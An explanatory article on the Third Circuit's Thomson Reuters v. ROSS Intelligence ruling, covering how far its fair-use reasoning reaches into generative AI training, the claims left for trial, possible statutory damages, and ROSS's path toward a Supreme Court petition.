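The Third Circuit's decision binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Many of the largest generative AI cases are in New York and California, where judges may find its reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

The panel emphasized that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but copyright lawyers expected others to test its reasoning almost immediately. Within weeks, the Copyright Alliance was citing the decision against OpenAI in New York, and Madigan (2026) argued in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that it was a bad sign for generative AI companies.

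Hughes (2025) reports in *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying* that Thomson Reuters itself argued that its dispute differed from others involving AI training. This was a sensible way to win because it let the judges rule against ROSS without deciding whether companies may train chatbots on novels.

Still, whether an AI system is generative is a poor guide to how far the ruling reaches. Sag calls Bibas's distinction "murky", and the ruling's reasoning about competition does little to support it. A chatbot trained on Westlaw headnotes to write new case summaries for lawyers would be generative, but it would also be more like Westlaw than ROSS was, since it would give users summaries instead of quotations. Thomson Reuters would have a stronger argument against the company that trained it than it had against ROSS.

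A case against a company that trained a general chatbot on headnotes along with billions of other pages would be harder to decide. Most of the chatbot's uses would be unrelated to legal research, but some lawyers would use it instead of Westlaw. The Third Circuit did not have to decide how to weigh one competing use among thousands.

Non-generative systems can also fall outside the ruling. If ROSS had used headnotes to train a program that detected forged legal documents, it would have had a much stronger argument that its use had a new purpose.

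### What is left for trial?

Bibas granted only partial summary judgment. The expired copyrights, the other accused headnotes, the Key Number System and the annotated opinions remain for trial.

ROSS may also have some room to argue about the headnotes that Bibas has not ruled on. Montgomery-Reeves notes that ROSS left the copying unchallenged only "for purposes of this appeal".

US law lets copyright owners who meet certain conditions choose a fixed damages award for each infringed work instead of proving their losses. The usual minimum is $750, and the maximum is $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, which depends partly on what ROSS knew. For 2,243 separate works, the total would be between about $1.7 million and $336 million. But the law treats the parts of a compilation as one work for this purpose, so ROSS could argue for a single award or only a few.

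Thomson Reuters also claims that ROSS interfered with LegalEase's contract. To win, it would have to show that ROSS knew of the contract and intentionally caused LegalEase to break it. The Third Circuit did not decide this claim, since Bibas had sent it only the questions of originality and fair use. Federal copyright law generally overrides state-law claims that merely repeat a complaint about copying. The automated downloading and shared passwords are therefore a firmer basis for the claim than the copied headnotes, but Bibas thought the evidence that ROSS knew about those practices was much less clear.

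### Rehearing and the Supreme Court

ROSS first said it would ask the Supreme Court to review the case, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026). Days later it decided to ask the full Third Circuit for a rehearing first, and the court's clerk granted its request for more time, according to PayAuthors' *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing* (2026).

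The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case on 2 December 2026, according to Faisal's report for the technology news site Paktechstan. ROSS's lawyer Yaira Dubin said the company would petition the Supreme Court and that the ruling exposes AI developers to severe liability.

ROSS normally has 90 days from the refusal to file its petition, so it has until 2 March 2027 unless it gets an extension. The justices accept only a small fraction of cases. Disagreement between appeals courts is one of the most common reasons they take a case, but no other appeals court had ruled on AI training when the Third Circuit decided this one. The justices also often prefer to wait until the lower courts have finished, and ROSS still faces a trial.
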